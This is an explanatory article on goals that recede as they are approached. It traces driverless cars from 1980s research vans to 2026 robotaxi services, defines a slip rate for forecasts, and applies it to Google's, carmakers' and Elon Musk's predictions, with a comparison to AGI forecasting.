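# Self-driving cars and general AI: goals that recede as they are approached

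## What it means for a goal to recede

A goal recedes when its expected date moves later at least as fast as time passes. People may make real progress every year, yet the goal still looks at least as far off as it did the year before. Self-driving cars are the usual modern example. They looked nearly ready several times between the 1980s and the 2010s, and each time the remaining work proved larger than their builders had expected.

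Self-driving cars have since become a less clear example of a receding goal, because taxis with nobody at the wheel now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) counted five cities for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, with five more promised for 2026. So the goal, or something close to it, arrived late. People disagree about how close, and much of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

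People now use this history to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Some take self-driving cars as a warning that AGI will seem a few years away for decades. Others see them as a hard problem that engineers eventually mostly solved. Both readings depend on what receded and by how much.

### What counts as a driverless car

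"Self-driving" has no fixed meaning. People use it for a car with no driver present, one that no person is driving, or one whose software does any part of the driving. The engineers' association SAE International dropped the term for that reason in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and sorted driving features into six levels by how they divide the driving between person and software.

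SAE defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. At Level 0 a person does the whole task. At Level 1 the software either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while the person watches the road and does the rest of the task. At Level 3 the software does everything, including watching the road, but a person must stay ready to take over within seconds of an alert. At Level 4 the car can also bring itself to a safe stop without human help if a part breaks or conditions change beyond what the system can manage. Levels 1 to 4 apply only under stated conditions, whereas a Level 5 car can go wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. According to Brooks, nobody claims to have reached Level 5.

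Driving at Levels 1 and 2 is supervised: the software does much or all of the driving while a person watches and must take over when it goes wrong. In driverless operation, no person in the vehicle is responsible for driving, so anyone aboard is a passenger and could be asleep. The two can look identical from the pavement and feel much the same from inside until something fails. A supervised system can make a mistake every hour and still be a product people want, provided the person catches the mistakes, but a driverless car has nobody aboard to catch them. Level 3 falls between the two. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language companion to the levels, distinguishes it from Level 4 by the reason a person must drive when prompted. The user of a Level 3 feature must do so to stay safe, while the user of a Level 4 feature may need to do so to reach the destination but never to stay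 safe.

The stated conditions are called the operational design domain. They are the places, speeds, weather and times in which the maker has designed and approved the system to work. You can learn very little from a level quoted without its domain. SAE gives the example of the airport shuttle, which has run at Level 4 for decades because it follows a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system on an open road in bad weather has a much harder task, so SAE warns against reading the levels as a ranking.

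The SAE standard also warns that its levels do not measure how well a car drives. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the designers intend the feature to do, and SAE's committee did not think that any set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype with an employee at the wheel, ready to take over, can therefore be a Level 4 vehicle on its first outing. A company that announces "Level 4" is saying what it intends the car to do and under which conditions.

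Another term that causes trouble is remote assistance, which means that staff outside the vehicle advise or help it when it requests help or gets stuck. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote employee sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. If the employee brakes or steers from a distance, SAE calls that remote driving and does not count it as automation.

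Brooks argues that a taxi service that relies on remote staff falls somewhat short of Level 4. He is probably wrong by the wording of the SAE standard, since its examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 vehicles. His stronger point is that around 2017 the public heard that the cars would drive without human help.

### What counts as general AI

AGI has no standard definition comparable to SAE's levels for self-driving cars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Some forecasters use the term for a system that can do the economic tasks people do, while others mean one that can form and pursue complex goals in many fields without a person specifying the method. A related term, transformative AI, is based on AI's effects. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world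 at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Two people could agree on every fact about the technology and still predict AGI dates decades apart, because one means human-level work and the other means tenfold growth. According to the same review, much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates comes from differing definitions like these. Similarly, a forecaster who switches definitions without saying so will appear to have changed her mind about the technology.

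In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels for cars to grade the autonomy of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on a user's behalf. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists their scheme alongside others that grade an agent by its role towards the user or by the user's remaining role. A scheme that borrows the car levels should also borrow the operational design domain. An agent that needs no supervision when it sorts invoices may need a great deal in a hospital, and an autonomy level alone doesn't show this difference.

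### Four complaints in one phrase

When someone says that a goal "keeps receding", they may have any of four things in mind.

In the plainest sense, a goal recedes when its expected date slips. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars made by senior executives around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. Establishing this kind of receding requires only dated forecasts and agreement on what would have counted as success. But a missed date doesn't explain the delay, which may be due to a lack of money, a slow regulator or a change in the boss's priorities. Brooks gives a clear example from another field in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In January 2026, the rocket company Blue Origin paused its short tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon. This pushed regular space tourism further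 off, although nobody had learned anything new about how hard it is.

Hidden difficulty is a different complaint, in which the builders discover that the job is bigger than they thought. In November 2025, a FedEx driver parked outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street was unloading a pallet for him, and its nine-foot cargo stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and was about to squeeze through the gap. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off, then had to do this twice more. He thinks any human driver would have worked out what the truck was going to do and turned round. An early list of driving tasks could easily leave out a skill like understanding a half-finished delivery.

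One anecdote proves little, and Brooks is giving his own reading of the field when he says people now generally accept that self-driving is much harder than they once believed. To show hidden difficulty, we would need to know what the engineers thought remained to be done at the start, what they had to add later, and which failures made them add it; a list of missed deadlines doesn't include that information.

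Sometimes a goal recedes because people raise the standard for reaching it. Once a machine can do a task, they conclude that the task never required intelligence. This habit is called the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute-force calculation without real understanding. The people who complain that the standard was raised are usually AI's defenders, who feel that they had already met it.

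Critics who complain of moved goalposts have a point, but raising the standard after a machine meets it is sometimes justified. People had treated chess as a test of intelligence partly because they assumed that only something with general intelligence could play it well. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was false, and it is reasonable to drop a test that turns out to measure something else. To tell an honest correction from a moved goalpost, we would need a criterion that someone wrote down before the success, along with the reason they gave for it at the time. A goal can recede in this sense without any missed deadline, since the machine may have met the original test earlier than predicted.

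In the remaining case, people keep the goal's name but narrow its meaning until someone can declare it met. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. Brooks observes that it now means an electric helicopter with several rotors, no wheels, and no way of moving once it has landed. "Self-driving car" has also shifted, from a family car that anyone could own to a taxi service in chosen cities. To show that a goal has narrowed, one has to compare each part of the original promise with the delivered product, including where it works, in what weather, and with how much human help. Narrowing a goal makes progress look larger than it was, while raising the standard makes it look smaller.

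It can be hard to tell whether an industry has narrowed a goal or a critic has raised the standard, because a single event may look like either. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off would operate in a major US city before 2032, even within a restricted area. By January 2025 he granted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, but he declined to count it because people help the cars remotely. In his view, the industry had narrowed the goal. A defender of Waymo could reply that the prediction does not mention remote help, and that Brooks raised the standard after Waymo had met it. The wording alone does not settle the matter, which also depends on what people in 2018 took "driverless" to exclude. In 2026 Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff when judging another of his predictions, that fifty large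 US cities would not have driverless taxi services before 2028. This makes that prediction easier to refute.

### Measuring the slip

Of these complaints, the slipping date is the easiest to put a number on. Write F(t) for the date that a forecaster names in year t. The slip rate s is how far the named date moves for each year that passes:

$$s = \frac{F(t_2) - F(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

s is the slope of the line on a graph with the date each forecast was made on the horizontal axis and the predicted date on the vertical axis.

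In 2015, an invented company expects its product in 2018. In 2017 it expects the product in 2020, and in 2020 it expects it in 2023. The expected date moves one year later for each year that passes, which is a slip rate of 1, so the product is three years away in every forecast. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

| Slip rate | Date named in 2015 | Date named in 2017 | Date named in 2020 | Years left at each forecast |
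|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 8, 6, 3 |
| 0.5 | 2021 | 2022 | mid-2023 | 6, 5, 3.5 |
| 1 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 2018 | 2022 | 2028 | 3, 5, 8 |

At a slip rate of 0, the forecast date stays the same and the wait shrinks by a year every year. At 1, the wait stays the same length, and above 1 it grows, so a goal counts as receding when its slip rate is 1 or more. A negative rate means that forecasters are moving the date earlier. The companies with rates of 0 and 1 both gave 2023 as their latest forecast when asked in 2020, so only their earlier forecasts give any reason to trust one company more than the other.

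Real forecasts seldom fall on a straight line. If the company in the third row had given 2019 as its forecast in 2017, the two steps would have rates of 0.5 and about 1.33, and the best-fitting line through all three points would have a slope of about 1.03. With so few points, one odd forecast can change the results, so the individual steps are worth checking as well as the overall slope.

### How a goal can slip for years and still arrive

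The number of years left changes by s − 1 each year. If the rate is below 1 and stays constant, a goal that is D years away arrives after

$$\frac{D}{1 - s}$$

years. The company with a rate of 0.5 thought in 2015 that it had six years to go, so it finishes after twelve, in 2027. With a rate of 0.9, a goal that looks three years away takes thirty. Anyone living through those thirty years would hear one broken promise after another, and would have decent grounds for cynicism, yet the goal would be getting nearer throughout.

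At a rate of exactly 1, the formula gives no arrival date, but it assumes that the rate never changes, and rates do change. Suppose a project needs ten years of work, but in 2015 its engineers can see only three of them. Each year they finish one year's worth of work and discover another year's worth that they had missed. From 2015 to 2022, their forecast completion date stays three years away. By then they have done seven years of work and found all the hidden part, so the date stops moving, and they finish in 2025. Up to 2022, their forecasts are identical to those of a project that will never end. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to examine the work itself and judge how much of it is still undiscovered.

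Even well-informed forecasters can have a rate of 1, meaning that their predicted date moves one year later each year. Suppose a goal depends on a single breakthrough, which has a one-in-four chance of coming in any given year, however long people have been trying. The average wait is four years, and it is still four years after a year passes without the breakthrough. A forecaster who quotes the average will therefore move her date one year later every year until the breakthrough comes. More generally, if forecasters learn nothing except that the goal has not arrived yet, the average expected date can only stay the same or move later, so some slip is normal for any goal that is still open.

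### Why one late project is not enough

Suppose a firm promises in 2015 to deliver in 2018, and in 2018 it asks for one more year and then delivers. Its delivery date moved one year in three, so its slip rate was one third. Any firm that misses its date and still means to deliver has to name a later one, which makes its slip rate positive. Most late projects slip in this way and still get finished.

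Calling a goal receding requires a series of forecasts with a slip rate of 1 or more. The forecasts should come from the same people, or at least from comparable ones. If enthusiasts made most of the forecasts in 2015 and sceptics made most of them in 2020, the predicted dates will get later even if no individual changed their mind. The forecasts should also concern the same goal. If forecasters narrowed the goal along the way, the measured slip rate will be too low because the later dates are for an easier task, and if they raised the standard, it will be too high.

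Brooks's chart of executives' missed forecasts is good evidence that many confident people were wrong, but it is not enough to calculate a slip rate. That would also require the next date each executive named, and some never named one. Brooks marks several forecasts as later retracted, and a retraction without a new date cannot be plotted. Any slope fitted to the remaining forecasts describes only the people who kept making predictions.

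## From test vehicles to paid driverless rides, 1986 to 2026

To judge the promises people made about driverless cars, you need to know what the cars could do at the time, under what conditions and with how much human help.

### Motorways and a campus path, 1986 to 1995

In the mid-1980s Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, put cameras and computers into a five-tonne Mercedes van called VaMoRs. In 1987 the van drove itself along more than 20 kilometres of a Bavarian autobahn that had not yet opened to traffic, reaching its top speed of 96 km/h.

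Computers of the time were far too slow to analyse a whole video image while the van was moving. Dickmanns's program instead kept a running estimate of the van's motion and the shape of the road. From this it predicted where the lane edges would appear in the next image, examined only small windows there, and used any error in the prediction to correct the estimate. The method suited a motorway, which bends gently and looks much the same from one moment to the next. There was no other traffic on that first run.

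Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began its own series of vehicles, the Navlabs, in 1986 with a Chevrolet van full of computer racks. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student there, described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered the van. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and an even coarser laser image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction. After Pomerleau trained it on artificial pictures of roads, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, less than half of walking pace. Within a few years, a later version could learn a new kind of road from about five minutes of a person's driving and steer at highway speed.

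Both groups made long journeys on ordinary roads in 1995. Dickmanns's team had moved to a Mercedes saloon called VaMP, which could follow other cars and change lanes in traffic. VaMP drove itself for about 95% of a roughly 1,750-kilometre trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark, at times above 170 km/h. The longest stretch without human help was 158 kilometres, but on average the safety driver stepped in about every 9 kilometres, or every four to five minutes at 120 km/h.

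In July of the same year, Pomerleau and his colleague Todd Jochem crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". Their software took a strip of the camera image ahead of the car, tried several possible curvatures, and picked the one that made the lane markings, tyre tracks and oil stains run straight. It steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The two researchers worked the accelerator and the brake the whole way, so by SAE's levels this was a Level 1 system, one level below VaMP.

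### Races with nobody aboard, 2004 to 2007

The American defence research agency DARPA wanted military vehicles that could drive with nobody inside, and it offered prize money to anyone who could build one. In its first race, in March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Nobody won the million-dollar prize. Carnegie Mellon's entry went furthest, covering a little over seven miles before it got stuck on an embankment at a hairpin bend.

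Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Its roof lasers could reliably map the ground only about 22 metres ahead, which was too short a distance for fast driving. The team therefore had the software learn the colour of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then search the camera image for the same colour further away. When the colours matched far ahead, the car could speed up.

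This was in some ways a remarkable improvement for a year and a half, but the desert course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. DARPA gave the teams the route as a dense list of coordinates two hours before the start, and staff followed each vehicle and could stop it by radio.

DARPA added traffic for the Urban Challenge of November 2007, held on the streets of a disused air base in California. Eleven vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law, taking turns at junctions, merging and parking. They shared the streets with one another and with cars driven by hired drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss came first. Two of the vehicles collided at low speed. Unlike the cars on the motorway trips twelve years earlier, these vehicles had nobody aboard, but they drove on a closed site with no pedestrians or cyclists and with officials ready to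 stop the race.

### Google's project, 2009 to 2020

Google hired several of the leading people from these races and started a project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The company aimed to complete 100,000 miles of automated driving on public roads and to drive each of ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human touching the controls. The team met both targets by late 2010. When Google made the project public that October, its cars had covered about 140,000 miles. Each car carried a trained driver at the wheel and an engineer watching the software.

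Around 2013 Google lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees who had promised to keep watching the road. Cameras inside the cars showed some of them doing their make-up, looking at their phones and, in at least one case, sleeping. The company gave up on the supervised product, which it could have sold while development continued, and decided to build only cars that needed no driver.

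In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin in a small Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The ride was a single outing on streets Google had prepared for, and the company announced it only in December 2016, when it spun the project off as Waymo.

Waymo began testing cars with no one in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, and opened a paid taxi service there in December 2018. Most of those early taxis still had an employee at the wheel. From the start of 2019 to September 2020, its cars there drove about 65,000 miles with no driver, compared with 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a trained operator in 2019 alone. In October 2020 Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service available to the general public, in about 50 square miles of suburbs with wide roads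 and little rain.

### Companies that gave up

Several well-funded competitors left the field. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended testing for months and transferred its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival, at the end of 2020.

Argo AI closed in October 2022, five months after it began running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. Ford and Volkswagen had put billions of dollars into the company, but it could not find new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when it pulled out, and moved its money to driver assistance. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

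Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, came closer to a large service. It opened driverless night-time rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 and began charging for them that June. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which braked but struck her too. After the taxi stopped, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began the usual manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

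Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operation across the country and never resumed it. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion since 2016, GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

So these projects ended because they lost funding and trust, before anyone had shown that they couldn't solve the technical problem. But the funding ran out partly because the remaining work was larger than investors had expected, and Waymo lasted partly because its parent company, Alphabet, could afford years of losses.

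### Waymo in 2026

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In March 2026 it reached 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, which cites the company's post on X. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the first year and fivefold again in the next eleven months, then doubled in the eleven months after that. eWeek had thought a million a week likely by early 2026 if the earlier pace continued.

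In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch, still gave the figure Waymo had reported earlier in 2026, "more than 500,000". Waymo had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, and a launch in Las Vegas later that month brought it to 15 cities. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) put the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles, up from roughly 3,000 in December 2025.

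The number of cities served is a poor measure of a fleet's size. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced a breakdown with more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The first three areas held about two thirds of the fleet. Opening a city also takes time. Waymo admitted its first public riders in Dallas and Houston from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone there in August.

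California publishes its own figures, which show an uneven year. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, worked through the state regulator's data for the third quarter:

- In April, Waymo gave a peak of about 330,000 rides a week in the state.
- By June this had fallen to about 315,000, and in July and August it averaged about 288,000.
- In September it jumped to about 357,000, or 1,528,823 rides in the month, which was a record and 50% more than a year before.

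Even with the record month, the quarter's ride total was 3% below the previous quarter's. Hubbard links the summer dip to a pause in freeway driving from May to the end of July. The timing makes this plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter while giving fewer rides, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard. Waymo may have been adding cars faster than customers, or moving them into place for new areas. If the national total was still near half a million in September, California supplied about 70% of it.

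Mileage grew more steadily. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of these, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for almost 9 million. These five add up to the total, so it appears to leave out the newer cities. The count starts in 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, and the first million took until early 2023, when Waymo (2023) published its results. The total was 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). More than half of all the miles came in the next nine months. In the spring of 2026 the fleet was covering a million miles about every two days.

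Waymo's service is now ordinary enough that in eight cities a thirteen-year-old can ride without an adult, using an account linked to a parent's. But it still has large gaps. In November, riders could not travel to or from Los Angeles's main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that month after California barred its cars from the state's freeways.

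Waymo remains small by the standards of the taxi trade. Half a million rides a week is about 26 million a year, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, according to Liberal.gr. That is roughly 500 Uber trips for every Waymo ride.

No one has shown that driverless rides cover their costs. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other ventures, so the loss is not all Waymo's, but *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (Infobae, 2026) notes that the division's revenue comes mainly from driverless rides and internet service. Investors are still willing to fund growth. They put $16 billion into Waymo in February, and lenders added a $5 billion loan in October.

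### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla instead sold supervised driving software to private owners for years, then opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car from the front seat. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik*, the company later moved these monitors into cars that followed behind, then withdrew them, but kept the ability to control a car remotely when necessary.

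By September 2026 Tesla was giving some rides without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee still rode along because of California's permit rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. The same article says Tesla had removed monitors from "most" of its operations outside the Bay Area, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* says that Tesla's ordinary cars often still had them.

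On 3 September Tesla also began public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas then had 420 of the company's autonomous vehicles registered, 45 of them Cybercabs. By early December, Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start them in Miami later that month.

Tesla has published two kinds of mileage total, unsupervised and "autonomous". It claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026 and one million on 3 September. Both figures exclude driving with a monitor, but Tesla did not say how much of the million came from paid rides rather than testing, or break it down by city. On 2 December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this total included supervised rides, or road tests from before the paid service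 began.

Between July and September, Tesla added about 100,000 unsupervised miles a week. At that rate, it would have had about 2.3 million by 2 December. To reach 10 million without counting supervised miles, its weekly mileage would have had to grow by about 20% every week for three months. Tesla has spoken of double-digit weekly growth, so this isn't impossible, but the total seems much more likely to include both kinds of driving. The last figure that clearly describes driverless operation is the million from September. Waymo had more than 200 times that many driverless miles by the end of June.

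### Services in China

China has the only other driverless taxi services of comparable size. In August 2022, the search company Baidu received permission to charge for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Baidu reported 3.1 million such rides on its service, Apollo Go, for the third quarter of 2025. That October, the service passed 250,000 in its busiest week, about six months after Waymo reached the same weekly number. By then Baidu counted 22 cities in its network, including some outside China.

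Pony.ai and WeRide, two younger Chinese companies, each reported a fleet of about a thousand robotaxis around the start of 2026. Both run paid services in China and have expanded to the Middle East, but neither carries paying passengers in the United States. All these figures come from the companies and are about a year old, and the numbers in this business can double in a year. They are good enough to show that robotaxi services don't depend on a single company or on American roads, but not to show who is ahead in December 2026.

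### How long each step took

The table lists the main stages, with the people aboard in the last column.

| Year | System | What it did | Who was in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | VaMoRs (Munich) | Over 20 km of empty autobahn at up to 96 km/h | Safety driver |
| 1989 | Navlab with ALVINN (Carnegie Mellon) | 400 m of campus path at 0.5 m/s | Researchers |
| 1995 | Navlab 5 (Carnegie Mellon) | Steered 2,797 of 2,849 miles across the US | Two researchers, who also controlled the speed |
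| 1995 | VaMP (Munich) | About 95% of some 1,750 km of motorway travel | Safety driver, stepping in about every 9 km |
| 2004 | Best DARPA desert entry | About 7 of 142 miles | Nobody |
| 2005 | Stanley (Stanford) | 132 miles of desert in just under 7 hours | Nobody |
| 2007 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon) | About 60 miles of closed streets with traffic | Nobody |
| 2010 | Google's test cars | About 140,000 miles on public roads in total | Trained driver and engineer |
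| 2015 | Google prototype | One ride on public streets in Austin | One blind passenger |
| 2020 | Waymo | Driverless rides for the public in suburban Phoenix | Passengers only |
| 2022 | Cruise | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco at night | Passengers only |
| 2026 | Waymo | 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities (March) | Passengers only |
| 2026 | Tesla | One million unsupervised miles in total (September) | Passengers, or nobody |

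Removing the driver was by far the longest step, taking 28 years from the autobahn run of 1987 to Mahan's ride in Austin. Opening a driverless service to the public took another five years, and reaching half a million rides a week took about five and a half more.

The 28 years reflect limited effort and technology as well as the difficulty of the problem. For much of that time, only a few university groups worked on it, with slow computers and without the laser sensors or detailed digital maps that later teams relied on. The first driverless ride came six years after Google began to spend heavily in 2009, and the public service came after eleven. An investor who saw Google's cars in 2010 had a shorter wait than one who saw VaMP in 1995, but it was still a decade before anyone could order a ride.

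Growth was also slow at first after the public opening. Waymo took two years and seven months from its opening in Phoenix to reach 10,000 rides a week across all its cities, and then two years and ten months to reach 500,000.

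## What was predicted about driverless cars, and how the predictions came out

The people who built or paid for driverless cars often said publicly when the cars would be ready. Nearly all the famous dates were too early. A few other forecasts were too pessimistic, and one that an outsider made in 2023 was almost exactly right.

### Google's dates

On 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law that let companies test self-driving cars on the state's roads. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the audience that people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Mountain View Voice (2012) also reported that he expected a broad group of employees to test the cars within a year and the general public to get them "several years after that".

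In September 2012 Brin predicted that people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. By September 2017 Waymo was giving rides to selected families around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel, so on a generous reading some people did experience them on time. In October 2020, eight years after the prediction, Waymo opened a driverless service that anyone could order.

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told a TED audience in *How a driverless car sees the road* that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. This puts the date at about September 2019, when Waymo's few driverless cars were confined to the suburbs of Phoenix and a teenager in California still needed a licence. People who repeat the line usually leave out the sentence before it, in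 which Urmson said the date was hard to give because the problem was so complicated.

Urmson later spoke of 30 to 50 years, but for a different event from the one in his 2015 remark. The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?* introduces a 2019 interview about when self-driving cars would be in common use, which could take decades after the first ones work. Treating the two dates as forecasts of the same event would give a slip rate between 7 and 12 and exaggerate his retreat. As head of Aurora, the company he co-founded after leaving Google, Urmson also expected the first small deployments in America within five years, and that forecast came true.

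### The carmakers' targets and Waymo's minivans

Between 2013 and 2017, most large carmakers named a year by which they would have driverless cars, usually 2020 or 2021. Nissan spoke of cars that people could buy, while Ford promised to mass-produce a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

In March 2018 Waymo planned for up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, and two months later it agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. According to Brooks, it had 1,500 Jaguars on the road in May 2025, had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar, and was preparing 2,000 more with a supplier in Arizona. dpa-AFX put Waymo's whole fleet in September 2026 at more than 4,000 vehicles, about a twentieth of the two orders combined. Waymo broke no promise, because "up to 62,000" set no minimum, but newspapers printed the number and readers took it for a forecast.

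| Date | Forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Brin: people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Rides with an employee at the wheel in 2017; public driverless service in 2020 |
| Aug 2013 | Nissan: several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Supervised driving only |
| March 2015 | Urmson: his son will not need a licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| July 2016 | BMW: fully automated car in series production | 2021 | Missed; a Level 3 option in Germany in 2024 |
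| Aug 2016 | Ford: driverless taxis in volume | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars, a million trips a day | About 2022 | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| May 2018 | Waymo: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | No end date | Waymo retired the model in 2023 |
| Feb 2026 | Waymo: over a million rides a week | End of 2026 | "More than 500,000" still the latest figure in December |

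The last row comes from SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026), where Waymo's co-chief executive described the company as on track for a million. That would have required rides to double between March and December. Waymo has done much better with its promises about opening cities, which it controls more directly than ridership. It promised five new ones for 2026 and opened ten.

### Musk, year by year

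Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast driverless cars more often than anyone else. In December 2015, he said that a car able to drive itself on any road and in any conditions was two years away (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He has given a new date every year since. The table lists one forecast from each year, with the predicted wait in calendar years.

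| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Year named | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | 2 |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy, before regulators approve it | 2018 | 2 |
| May 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | 2 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | 1 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | 1 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | 2020 | 0 |
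| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a person | 2021 | 0 |
| April 2022 | On a par with a person or better | 2022 | 0 |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | 0 |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 1 |
| April 2025 | Passengers can sleep, in many US cities | 2025 | 0 |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless in a quarter to a half of the US | 2026 | 0 |

Every deadline up to 2025 passed unmet. The 2026 deadline is a few weeks away. In November, Tesla had driverless cars in eight cities in two states, but the cars it sells to the public still need a person watching.

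From the first forecast to the last, the slip rate is

$$s = \frac{2026 - 2017}{2026 - 2015} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82$$

A least-squares line uses all twelve points. With t for the year of the forecast, F for the year named, and bars for averages, its slope is

$$s = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(F-\bar F)}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2} = \frac{115.5}{143} \approx 0.81$$

Both figures are below 1, so by the definition used so far Musk's goal did not recede. This sounds wrong, and the last column shows why. From 2015 to 2020 the named year moved three years in five, a rate of 0.6, and the wait shrank from two years to none. A forecast can't name a past year, so after that the date could only move along with the calendar. From 2020 to 2026 it moved six years in six, a rate of 1.

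A listener in 2018 might have tried to correct for Musk's optimism by using his record. In 2015 he had predicted a wait (D) of two years, and over the next three years his predicted date slipped by two years, a rate (s) of two thirds. The formula D/(1 − s) then gives a wait of six years from 2015, or 2021. Tesla did not carry paying passengers without an employee watching until 2026, about five years after even this corrected date.

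The result also depends on where the series starts. In October 2014 Musk gave 2023 as the date for a car in which you could fall asleep and wake up at your destination. Including that forecast lowers the fitted slope to 0.58. That forecast was also closer to the truth than any he made in the following eight years. But the calculation understates the true slip, because his recent forecasts are for particular states and cities, an easier goal than the 2015 forecast, which was for every road.

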